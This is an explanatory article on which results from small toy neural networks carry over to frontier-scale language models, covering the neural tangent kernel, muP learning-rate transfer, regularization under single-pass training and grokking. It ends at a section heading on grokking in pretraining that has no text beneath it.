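# What separates toy-model results that transfer to frontier-scale AI models from those that fail

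## What is a toy model, and what would it mean for its result to transfer?

In deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, a toy model is a network, dataset or equation that researchers deliberately make small or simple so that they can solve its behaviour exactly or inspect all of it. The largest networks, the language models behind today's chatbots and software agents, have hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers and cost too much to train repeatedly for controlled comparisons. Much of what researchers know about how such networks learn therefore comes from smaller ones. Even so, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model.

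A small-scale result transfers if it still holds at frontier scale, meaning the model size, data and computation used for the strongest current models. Some results have transferred, some have held only in part, and some were misleading.

### How a network is trained

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) of an input x and parameters θ, also called weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defines a training run by its architecture (the form of f), data, task, and learning rule with starting weights. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. For a language model, the data are text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

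Training starts from random weights and repeats one operation, the gradient step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L holds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move downhill. In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses the whole dataset. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a random sample of examples called a batch, so the gradient takes less compute but is a noisy estimate of the full one. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

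AdamW, long the default optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Apart from small corrections, it changes the weight by −η(m/√v + λw). Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size, which is why AdamW is called an adaptive optimizer. The λw term, called weight decay, pulls each weight slightly towards zero.

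Hyperparameters are settings that someone must choose before training, such as the learning rate η, the regularization strength λ, the batch size and the number of layers. Their best values often change with the size of the network, which makes it hard to compare networks of different sizes.

### Three kinds of small setting

Some toy models are simple enough to solve with pen and paper. A deep linear network is a product of matrices, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x, with the nonlinear steps of an ordinary network taken out. It can represent nothing that a single matrix could not. Its training is still nonlinear in the weights, though, and with suitable starting weights and decorrelated inputs the equations have an exact solution: the network picks up the components of the input–output correlation one after another, the strongest first. Kernel regression, the other standard case, predicts from similarity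 to the training examples, with a similarity function fixed in advance. A real network reduces to it when its weights move so little that a first-order expansion around the starting point θ₀ describes it throughout:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Theorists can accurately predict the test error of a model in lazy training, but such a model lacks feature learning, in which the network's internal representations change substantially to fit the task.

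A second approach keeps the nonlinear network and simplifies the task. Researchers train a small transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) on a task such as addition modulo a prime, where they know the right algorithm and can inspect every weight. Researchers discovered grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect, through this kind of work. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, a "playground" of controlled training examples for measuring reasoning, knowledge and the handling of hierarchical structure in networks with fewer than 100 million parameters.

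Proxy models are scaled-down versions of a real training run, with much the same architecture, data and optimizer, used to predict the large run or choose its settings. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used them to choose a batch size. The team had planned to train its 375-billion-parameter flagship on batches of 67 million tokens. It tested the scaled-down equivalent on networks 61 layers deep and only 512 to 768 units wide. Halving the batch lowered their final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, so the team halved the flagship's batch too. The proxies' gain on held-out data was much smaller, at most 1.1%, and disappeared at one of the three widths. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that small experiments are common in language-model development, for choosing data mixtures as well as hyperparameters, and that their results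 are not always reliable.

A proxy model seems the safest of these settings because it leaves out the least. But increasing model size also changes other things, including how long training lasts and which data still help.

### What a frontier training run looks like

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. Developers who release their models' weights publish more. Two of their accounts from autumn 2026, *K2-Horizon* and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, give a fair picture of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

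| | K2 flagship | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 375 billion, 23 billion active per token | 552 billion, 8 to 16 billion active per token |
| Training tokens | 15.1 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Batch size | 34 million tokens | 100.6 million tokens |
| Gradient steps | 450,000 | about 447,000 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon for most weight matrices, AdamW for normalization and other non-matrix weights |
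| Learning rate | short warm-up, then constant; decay to a tenth of the peak in the following stage | short warm-up, constant to 28 trillion tokens, then decay to a tenth of the peak by 40 trillion |

Muon is a newer optimizer that reshapes the averaged gradient of a whole weight matrix so that the update has about equal strength in every direction. Both runs use mini-batches, since even a batch of 100 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the data. Both also lower the learning rate late in training.

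The training loss ends far from zero. The K2 flagship averaged 0.98 over its last 1,000 pretraining steps. If that is in natural-log units, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 38%. The training is also not lazy. Simon and colleagues give the lack of feature learning as a main reason why linearized networks are unrealistic, and developers often scale initial weights and learning rates with width in a way that preserves feature learning. The best-known recipe for this is maximal update parametrization (muP).

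"Single-pass" is the part of this description that needs the most qualification. Four of the smaller K2 models trained on 22 trillion tokens from a 22-trillion-token corpus, so they went through the corpus once, including any repeats it already contained. DeepSeek's data pipeline, however, includes an epoch count, which implies that some samples recur, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes repeating high-quality text as a prevalent practice. Text can also recur in reworded form. The K2 Team took 800 billion tokens of machine-written mathematics solutions and had a model rewrite them as 566 billion tokens of study guides and 1.5 trillion tokens of dialogue. DeepSeek filters out model-generated text that adds little information because it regards such text as implicit duplication. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026)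 expects computing power to outgrow the supply of text, so that developers must go over a fixed corpus many times, which can cause held-out loss to start rising again. Toy results about repeated data may therefore become more relevant to large models than they were a few years ago.

The stages after pretraining also differ from it. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and continues on a smaller, curated set of demonstrations. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are in a nearly linearized regime at this stage, so a theorem about lazy networks could hold for fine-tuning even if it fails for pretraining. It is unclear how widely that evidence applies, because fine-tuning has grown. The K2 flagship's final round used 330 billion tokens, more than GPT-3's entire training run in 2020. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempts, and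 training makes the successful ones more likely. The model therefore generates its own training data, which shift as it changes. Few of the classic toy settings allow for this.

### Which part of the error is left to reduce

Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, uses a simple identity to explain why so much advice from small networks fails on language models:

test error = (test error − training error) + training error

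The bracketed term is the generalization gap, which is how much better the network fits the training examples than new ones. The remaining term reflects how well the network fits the data.

In a small image classifier, nearly all the test error is the gap between training and test error. Xiao trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures. The training error fell to zero while the test error levelled off above it. With a transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, training and test error stayed together throughout, even as Xiao scaled the model up 500-fold and the computation 250,000-fold. All the remaining error was therefore training error.

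The consequences are visible in L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss to limit overfitting. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4% and lowered training accuracy from about 86% to 81%, as expected when overfitting decreases. In a 151-million-parameter language model that was not overfitting, it barely changed the evaluation loss, from 2.980 to 2.975, while weight decay lowered the loss to 2.952. The two methods are equivalent up to a rescaling under plain SGD, but not under AdamW.

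The split also needs a refinement for language. Text is partly unpredictable, so some of the training error would remain for any model. Scaling laws make this explicit. In the most widely used form, the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to a set of training runs. Computation C is roughly 6ND, since every token passes through every active parameter. The best split of C between N and D has N growing as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)), so both reducible terms fall as C^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b were both 0.3, for example, ten times the computation would remove about 29% of the reducible loss.

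### Four things that can transfer

People can mean different things when they say a toy result "holds at scale". The weakest claim is that the same phenomenon occurs in both the toy model and the large one. For example, deep linear networks learn the strongest components of a task first, and ordinary nonlinear networks often learn simple functions before complex ones. The result transfers in this sense even if the exact equations apply only to linear networks.

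A stronger claim is that the mechanism is the same. Induction heads, attention circuits that continue a repeated pattern, would be an example if they do the same job in a large language model as in a two-layer transformer. A phenomenon can carry over without its mechanism. Penalizing large weights helped both of Xiao's networks, but only the image network had a generalization gap for the penalty to narrow.

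An even stricter standard for transfer is that the numbers extrapolate to larger models. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss at 268 million parameters with good accuracy, provided they had tuned the small models thoroughly.

The last kind of result is a ranking of two methods, which is usually what a developer wants to know. A ranking can survive poor numerical predictions when one method is far ahead. But the methods people compare tend to be close, and then the extrapolation has to be more accurate than the difference between them. *Physics of Language Models* reports that Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring tokens, kept their advantage from artificial tasks up to models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. In the K2 Team's work, by contrast, the data mixture that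 did best in 1.5-billion-parameter runs was predicted to be the worst of three at 32 billion, because mathematics and instruction-style text help small models quickly and then saturate, while web text keeps helping. The extrapolated gap between best and worst was only about two benchmark points and remains a prediction, but the team used it to choose its mixture.

A finding can pass the first of these tests and fail the last. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the signal: before each block (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). They fitted scaling laws at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. Both designs followed a law of the expected form, so the phenomenon was present in tiny models, and pre-norm was better over the sizes they tested. Beyond that range, the predicted winner depended on how they fitted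 the laws. Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm if each design had its own E, but not if they shared one. As N and D grow, the formula's other two terms vanish, so the comparison depends on the two estimates of E. Runs this small give poor estimates of E because the other terms still make up so much of their loss.

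## Do results about networks whose features barely change apply to networks that learn features?

Large networks have thousands of neurons in each layer, so one way to simplify them is to let the width go to infinity. Physicists similarly derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many molecules and apply it to a real bottle of air. Neural networks have two such limits. In one, the internal features barely change during training, and its predictions about real networks were mostly too pessimistic. In the other, the features keep changing, and this limit led to a method developers can use to choose the learning rates of large language models. For a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, the two limits differ by a factor of √n in how the output is scaled.

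### Two ways to make a network infinitely wide

Consider the network

f(x) = s · [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)]

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ. The function φ is nonlinear, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and s is a fixed output multiplier. The weights start as random numbers whose size does not depend on n. The features are the values φ(wᵢ·x), so they change only if the incoming weights change.

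Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Gradient descent coordinates the changes to the neurons, so their effects on the output add up instead of cancelling. If each neuron's incoming weights move by δ, the output changes by about s × n × δ.

With s = 1/√n, the output changes by √n × δ, so each neuron needs to move by only about 1/√n to change the output by about 1. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, this is about 1% of a weight's starting size. With s = 1/n, the output changes by δ, so each neuron has to move by about 1, however wide the layer is.

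The next term in the expansion, which comes from the curvature of φ, is at most about s × n × δ². With s = 1/√n, this term shrinks as 1/√n, so a first-order approximation becomes exact as the layer widens. With s = 1/n, it can stay as large as the first-order term.

The learning rate η differs too. A gradient step moves the incoming weights by about ηs and the output by about ηs²n. For each step to change the output by about 1, η can stay constant when s = 1/√n but must grow in proportion to n when s = 1/n.

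Researchers used the 1/√n scaling first because it keeps an untrained network's output at about 1. Before training, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √n in size. The usual rule for setting initial weights follows the same logic. Simon and colleagues recount that researchers began with untrained networks and chose the scale that kept signals from vanishing or exploding. When they later trained these networks, they were surprised that the features hardly moved.

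### The neural tangent kernel

If the weights barely move, the network behaves like its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀. This linearized model is still nonlinear in the input x, but its training depends on a single function of two inputs, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

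K is large when the weight changes that raise the output at x′ also raise it at x. A small gradient step changes the prediction at x by

Δf(x) = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ) · ∂L/∂f(xⱼ)

Each training example xⱼ therefore shifts the prediction in proportion to its own error signal and its similarity to x.

In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that under the 1/√n scaling, as every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide, K stops depending on the random starting weights and stays constant during training. With a squared-error loss, the training equation then has an exact solution. The error splits into independent components, and each shrinks as e^(−λt) over training time t, where λ is the eigenvalue of K for that component. Theorists could then calculate which functions a network would learn quickly and how its test error would depend on the data.

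### Lazy networks compared with ordinary ones

Infinite width is not necessary for this behaviour. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, used the name lazy training for any run in which a model stays close to its linearization until training stops. For squared error, they showed that this happens when

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

Here f₀ is the model's initial predictions, y is the targets, and Df and D²f are the model's first and second derivatives with respect to its weights at the start of training. If the initial output is near zero, multiplying the output by a constant α divides κ by α, so almost any model becomes lazy with a large enough α.

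Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 neurons trained to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons on two-dimensional inputs. They multiply the larger network's output by α/n, where n is its number of neurons. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and turn until they cluster around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, the weights hardly move, although the training loss still falls. The 1/√n scaling corresponds to α ≈ 14 at this width. In the original version of the experiment, Chizat and colleagues instead made the network lazy by enlarging its initial weights. With 100-dimensional inputs, its test error rose with the size of the initial weights.

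They also tried lazy training on real images from CIFAR-10. They widened two standard image networks and multiplied their outputs by ten million to linearize them. The linearized VGG-11 reached 61.7% test accuracy, against 89.7% with ordinary training. The linearized ResNet reached 56.7%, against 91.0% with ordinary training. An older method with random, untrained features had reached 84.2%.

These gaps overstate how much fixed features reduce accuracy. The linearized networks failed to fit even their training data, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of those pictures correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some components have eigenvalues so small that gradient descent barely fits them. A linearized network that Sanjeev Arora and colleagues designed to avoid the problem had reached 77.4% accuracy without training on altered copies of the pictures.

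In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly error falls as the number of training examples D grows, fitting error ∝ D^(−β). This is more informative than comparing accuracy on one dataset. They used the same optimizer settings to train three models to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic pictures: a small convolutional network, its infinite-width kernel, and the kernel of the finite network at its starting weights.

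| Model | Exponent β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Finite network's kernel at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times |

Because the exponents differ, the network's advantage grows with the dataset, so a comparison on a small dataset would understate it. The network kept the better exponent when Vyas and colleagues cut its learning rate tenfold, used full-batch training or removed early stopping. They also tested a common correction to the theory, which adds higher-order terms fixed at the starting weights, but it did not match the network either.

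Under the 1/√n scaling, with a fixed training set, widening the network first raised its accuracy and then lowered it towards the kernel's. The theorem therefore held for extremely wide networks but was a poor guide to the widths people use. Vyas and colleagues point out that it applies when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, whereas in practice the examples far outnumber the neurons in a layer. Their evidence comes from small networks on two-class image tasks, and they do not claim that it holds for all data and architectures.

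### Where the lazy picture holds

The kernel can correctly rank tasks by difficulty even when it predicts a network's error poorly. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports that the match between a task and the kernel at the starting weights is a good measure of how hard the task is for a deep network relative to other tasks.

The approximation is also more plausible when training starts from weights that already contain useful features, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning language models is nearly linear. Linearizing around pretrained weights gives a kernel made of learned features rather than random ones. Vyas and colleagues found that such kernels improve steadily as the network sees more data before it is linearized. However, when they fixed the amount of earlier training and gave the kernel increasing amounts of new data, it improved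 more slowly than the network did. This suggests that the lazy approximation suits short fine-tuning on a small dataset better than the very long fine-tuning stages of recent models.

Another natural use is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Simon and colleagues list it among the practical benefits of deep-learning theory. The formula for Δf(x) is a sum over training examples, so in a lazy network each example's contribution is one term of the sum. For a real network, the estimate is accurate only to the extent that K stays roughly constant over the stage of training being studied.

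### A limit in which features change

Around 2018, several groups studied the 1/n scaling for networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu (2020) extended it to deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They considered every way of scaling each layer's multiplier, each layer's initial weights and the learning rate as powers of n. Some combinations make the network's signals grow without bound as it widens, and others prevent training from changing its output. They proved that all the rest lead either to a kernel limit or to a limit with feature learning, never to a mixture, as long as the number of training steps does not grow with the width.

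The default settings in common software put very wide networks in the kernel regime. With these settings, a very wide network is stable only if the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, where n is the width, and its features then stop changing in the limit. Networks of ordinary width do learn features with the same settings, so the theorem does not apply to them. But widening them with these settings leads to the wrong limit, where they no longer learn features.

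Yang and Hu proposed muP, in which every layer changes as much as it can without making the signals explode. They computed its infinite-width limit for Word2Vec, an early method that represents words as vectors, and for recognizing handwritten characters from a few examples. The vectors for American cities and states separated in the muP limit but were essentially random in the kernel limit. On both tasks, the muP limit outperformed the kernel and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened. Vyas and colleagues saw the opposite under the 1/√n scaling. Yang and Hu's result is what one would expect if practical networks approximate infinite ones, an idea that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis.

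Researchers chose the two limits by different criteria. They reached the lazy limit through a condition on untrained networks and kept working on it largely because they could solve it. Neither reason ensured that the limit would preserve what makes deep networks work. Yang and Hu started from a property of useful networks, that their features change during training, and worked out which scalings preserve it. The resulting limit is harder to solve but much closer to practice. Tractability is therefore a poor guide to whether a toy model's results will transfer. It matters more whether the simplification keeps the property that the result depends on.

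### How muP sets the learning rates

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the method with a linear network that has one input, one output and n hidden neurons: f(x) = (V·U)x. With standard settings, each entry of the input weights U starts at a size of about 1 and each entry of the output weights V at about 1/√n. One gradient step with learning rate 1 adds θV to U and θU to V, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The new output is

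f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1, so it is about n, and the output grows without bound as the network widens. Dividing the learning rate by n prevents this, but each entry of U then changes by only about 1/n^(3/2), so the input layer practically stops learning.

MuP starts the entries of V at about 1/n instead of 1/√n, and makes V's learning rate proportional to 1/n and U's proportional to n. The second and third terms become (θ/n) U·U and θn V·V, which are both about θ. Each entry of U changes by θn times an entry of V, which is also about θ. Both layers now learn at a rate that does not depend on the width. This setup is the 1/n scaling of the earlier network in a different notation.

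The same reasoning gives rules for deeper networks:

| Weights | Variance at the start | Learning rate, SGD | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | constant | proportional to n | constant |
| Hidden layers | 1/n | constant | proportional to 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n² | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

The last column is for Adam, the optimizer that AdamW builds on. Adam changes every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n of these changes, so its learning rate must shrink as 1/n. A neuron in the input layer adds up a fixed number, so its learning rate can stay constant. For transformers, muP also changes how attention is scaled. Attention compares two vectors with d entries each by their dot product, which is usually divided by √d. That scaling is right for unrelated vectors, but training makes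 the vectors related, so muP divides by d instead.

To use muP, a developer sets up the large model with these rules, searches for the best settings on a narrow version of it, and copies them to the large model.

### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The proxy had the same 32 blocks but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, so it had only about 40 million parameters. A random search on the proxy used 7% as much computation as pretraining the large model. With the settings copied from the proxy, the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. Across all the evaluations, it performed about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

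Not all of that gain is due to muP. The rerun mistakenly encoded word positions differently, and the muP model used higher numerical precision because its training had kept diverging. The experiment still shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well at 6.7 billion parameters.

Smaller experiments isolate the effect of muP more clearly. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, training diverged when settings were copied from a 13-million-parameter proxy without muP. With muP, the test loss was 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned baseline, and the search used about as much computation as pretraining BERT-large once. On a translation task, copying settings without muP also failed, while copying them with muP slightly outperformed tuning the full model directly with the same amount of computation.

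The method does not reliably transfer settings for dropout (randomly switching off neurons) or weight decay, because the best amount of regularization depends on the size of the dataset as well as the network.

### Depth, new optimizers and modest widths

The original theory covers width, but large models are also deeper. *Tensor Programs V* reports that most settings transferred across depth in pre-norm transformers but not in post-norm ones. Later methods scale down each block's output as the number of layers, L, grows. Depth-muP multiplies it by 1/√L and CompleteP by 1/L. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues copied learning rates from 3-layer to 192-layer transformers and got consistently lower losses with the 1/L rule than with no depth scaling. The two rules lead to different solutions,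 and Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

Newer optimizers exposed a weakness in the infinite-width limit. Qiu and colleagues derived muP rules for optimizers that, like Muon, transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. The rules improved transfer in every case, but for several optimizers the best learning rate still rose with width. The limit assumes that width grows while the batch size and number of steps stay fixed, so each update involves very few directions compared with the width. A real batch can contain millions of tokens, and its update can involve nearly as many directions as the matrix has. Applying the optimizer to blocks of fixed size, or rescaling each update to a set strength, mostly solved the problem.

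Long training runs raise a similar concern. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) notes that rigorous analyses of muP cover only a fixed number of steps, and proposes a version of Muon that keeps the weights and updates at the required scale throughout training. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) cites conflicting practical results for language models and image generators. Qiu and colleagues cite larger experiments with Adam in which muP set the learning rate considerably too high, and suggest fitting a correction when the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

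It is also not obvious why muP works at the widths people use. The proxy has to be wide enough for the best learning rate to have settled, yet narrow enough that more width still lowers the loss, since otherwise there would be no need for the large model. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) gives a condition for when both hold. Near the best learning rate, the loss is roughly a parabola, so an error of b in the learning rate raises the loss by about b². Suppose that, as the width n grows, the loss approaches its infinite-width value as n^(−p) and the best learning rate approaches its own as n^(−q). Tuning on a proxy then beats tuning the large model directly if 2q > p. If p and q were both 1/2, for example, a proxy 16 times wider would have a quarter of the loss gap but only a sixteenth of the extra loss from copying its learning rate.

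MuP does not guarantee that this condition holds. Hayou proved that the best learning rate in linear networks approaches a nonzero constant as width grows, but this would be of little use if it approached the constant slowly. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that real models meet the condition because of how they learn. In transformers of different widths, a few dominant directions in each weight matrix produced most of the fall in the loss, and their contribution was almost the same at every width. In this explanation, those directions would largely determine the best learning rate. The many remaining directions produced the extra benefit of width, mainly on harder examples. The explanation fits training with Muon less well, because progress was spread over more directions.

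Ghosh and colleagues also built a case where transfer fails under muP. They trained two-layer networks on an artificial task whose answer depends on a few hidden directions in random data. The best learning rate barely changed as the networks widened, then shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192. A developer who had tested several smaller widths would have seen a stable optimum and still chosen a poor learning rate for the larger networks.

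## Do results from repeated training on small datasets hold when each example is seen once?

Small experiments also differ from frontier runs in how often the network trains on each example. A standard ImageNet run goes through the same pictures about 100 times, while a language model in pretraining trains on most of its text once or a few times. Many well-known findings about how networks train come from runs that repeat their data and depend on overfitting, and most of these did not transfer to single-pass training. Some are becoming relevant again as developers run short of new text and repeat what they have.

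### Why single-pass training leaves little to regularize

Regularization accepts a slightly higher training error in exchange for a smaller generalization gap. If there is no gap, only the cost remains.

Single-pass training has almost no gap between training and test loss because the network hasn't yet trained on the examples in each new batch. The loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the test loss, and its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the test loss's gradient, so each step goes downhill on the test loss, apart from noise. On a second pass, the estimates are biased because the weights already depend on the examples, and part of each gradient comes from accidental details of those examples.

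Xiao tested three image-classification practices on language models. L2 regularization, one of the three, helped his image network but barely changed the language model's loss. With both L2 regularization and weight decay, the loss was 2.983, slightly worse than the 2.980 with neither.

The other two habits rely on implicit regularization, a side effect of the optimizer's settings that favours solutions that generalize well. One is to set the learning rate close to the largest value that keeps training stable. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, large and small learning rates both brought the training error to zero, but the large ones gave a lower test error, and the best rate was near the limit. For language models, the best rate was far below the limit. This held when Xiao changed the optimizer, batch size or model size, and when he removed weight decay or the learning-rate schedule. Training at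 the largest stable rate looked smooth but ended at a higher loss than training at the best rate.

The last habit is to use small batches. On ImageNet, with 100 passes over the data for every batch size, smaller batches raised training error but lowered test error, as expected of a regularizer. Xiao then trained language models of 19 million and 151 million parameters with batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences, searching over 11 learning rates for each batch size. The loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. The absence of overfitting explains why the smallest batches had no special advantage, but Xiao leaves open why the best size lies where it does.

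### What gradient noise does in a single pass

Batch size affects both the noise in each gradient and the number of steps a given amount of data allows. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) separated these effects by comparing runs after equal numbers of steps. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, and GPT-2-small on web text. They also trained an image network on ImageNet for ten passes, using altered copies of the images to approximate single-pass training.

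When the data repeated, large-batch runs led at first but levelled off at a worse test loss than small-batch runs. In single-pass training, large-batch runs led throughout, and the only benefit of small batches was less computation per step.

Noise from small batches might have sent the network towards a different, worse solution, or it might have made the network follow the same path less accurately. To test this, Vyas and colleagues increased the batch size partway through a noisy run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, sometimes with a delay. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also made similar predictions once the noise was made equal. Both results support the second explanation.

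A quadratic loss, L(w) = wᵀHw, shows how this can happen. If each gradient has independent noise with mean zero, the average of the noisy weights is exactly the path w* of noiseless gradient descent, and the expected loss is

E[L(w)] = L(w*) + E[(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)]

The last term is never negative and grows with the noise. But the loss of a real network is not quadratic, and in artificial examples noise can help training escape poor solutions, so the evidence for real networks comes from the experiments.

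Some regularizers can still help in a single pass. Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay can improve the result, as it did in Xiao's language model. Since there was no gap between training and test performance to narrow, it presumably helped by changing the optimization. A method can work through several mechanisms, so its name is a poor guide to whether it will transfer.

The small-batch advantage is also easy to confuse with the gradient noise scale, which Sam McCandlish and colleagues introduced in 2018 to estimate how large a batch can usefully be. Let G be the exact gradient and Σ the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Averaging over B examples leaves noise with an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/B, which equals |G|² when B is the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|². Well below this size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed without using more data. Well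 above it, extra examples add little because the gradient estimate is already accurate. This argument concerns only the speed of optimization and does not require the network to see any example twice. It carries over to language models, and Min (2026) notes in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* that developers often increase the batch to about the point where data efficiency starts to fall.

### Grokking on arithmetic tables

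Grokking is the best-known finding from training on repeated data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of mathematical operations. Their most famous run used division modulo 97, and the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the equations alone how the numbers were related.

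Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other half of the table, stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. With batches of 512, the size used in most of the experiments, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set.

The delay depended on how much of the table the network saw. In a task that combined permutations of five objects, the network needed at least about a quarter of the table to generalize. Near that minimum, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. With much larger fractions, training and validation accuracy rose together and grokking disappeared.

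Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes to training. The network could still generalize without it, and Power and colleagues turned it off in the famous run to show how late generalization could begin.

Accuracy also makes the change look more abrupt than it is. It measures only whether the network's top answer is right, so it can stay flat while the probabilities change. In the same run, the validation loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, then fell. The delay is still visible in the loss, but the network was changing while accuracy was flat. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) cite work by Kumar and colleagues that attributes much of grokking's striking appearance to the choice of metric.

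### Large initial weights as a cause

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay by the overall size of the weights, w, defined as the square root of the sum of their squares. They found the lowest training loss at each value of w and the corresponding test loss. On small datasets, the training loss falls until w reaches a critical size w_c and then stays near zero, which gives an L-shaped graph. The test loss is lowest near w_c and rises on both sides, which gives a U-shaped graph.

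A network that starts with w₀ far above w_c soon finds weights that fit the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so it gives the weights no reason to move further. If weight decay is the only remaining force, it shrinks the weights as w₀e^(−γt), where γ is its strength and t is training time. They reach the critical size after

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay before the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a small network trained on 100 examples to imitate another network. When they started with small weights instead, the network generalized quickly regardless of the weight decay.

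They then produced grokking on ordinary data. They cut the training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 60,000 pictures to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and multiplied the initial weights by six. The film-review network overfitted within 100 steps but did not start to generalize until about step 1,000. With normal initial weights, it generalized early. With the full set of reviews, training and test error depended on the weights in a similar way, so large initial weights could not produce the delay. Keeping the weights small also almost eliminated grokking on arithmetic.

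Arithmetic produces grokking even with normal initial weights. Liu and colleagues argue that this happens because the critical size depends on how the network represents the numbers. For addition with p numbers, a network with a good representation has to distinguish only about p cases, while one with a random representation has to distinguish about p². Initial weights that suit the random representation are therefore too large for the good one. This explanation fits the evidence on lazy training, where large initial weights also let a network fit its training data without learning useful features.

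The formula does not cover every case. Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay, and so did Liu and colleagues in a network that predicted a property of molecules. Something else in the training must have supplied the regularization in those cases. The timing can also vary with the random starting weights. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) describes experiments on a model with 12,000 parameters. In single runs, whether the model grokked seemed to depend on the number of processor threads or the use of a GPU, but both effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs with different random seeds.

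### Does grokking occur in language-model pretraining?

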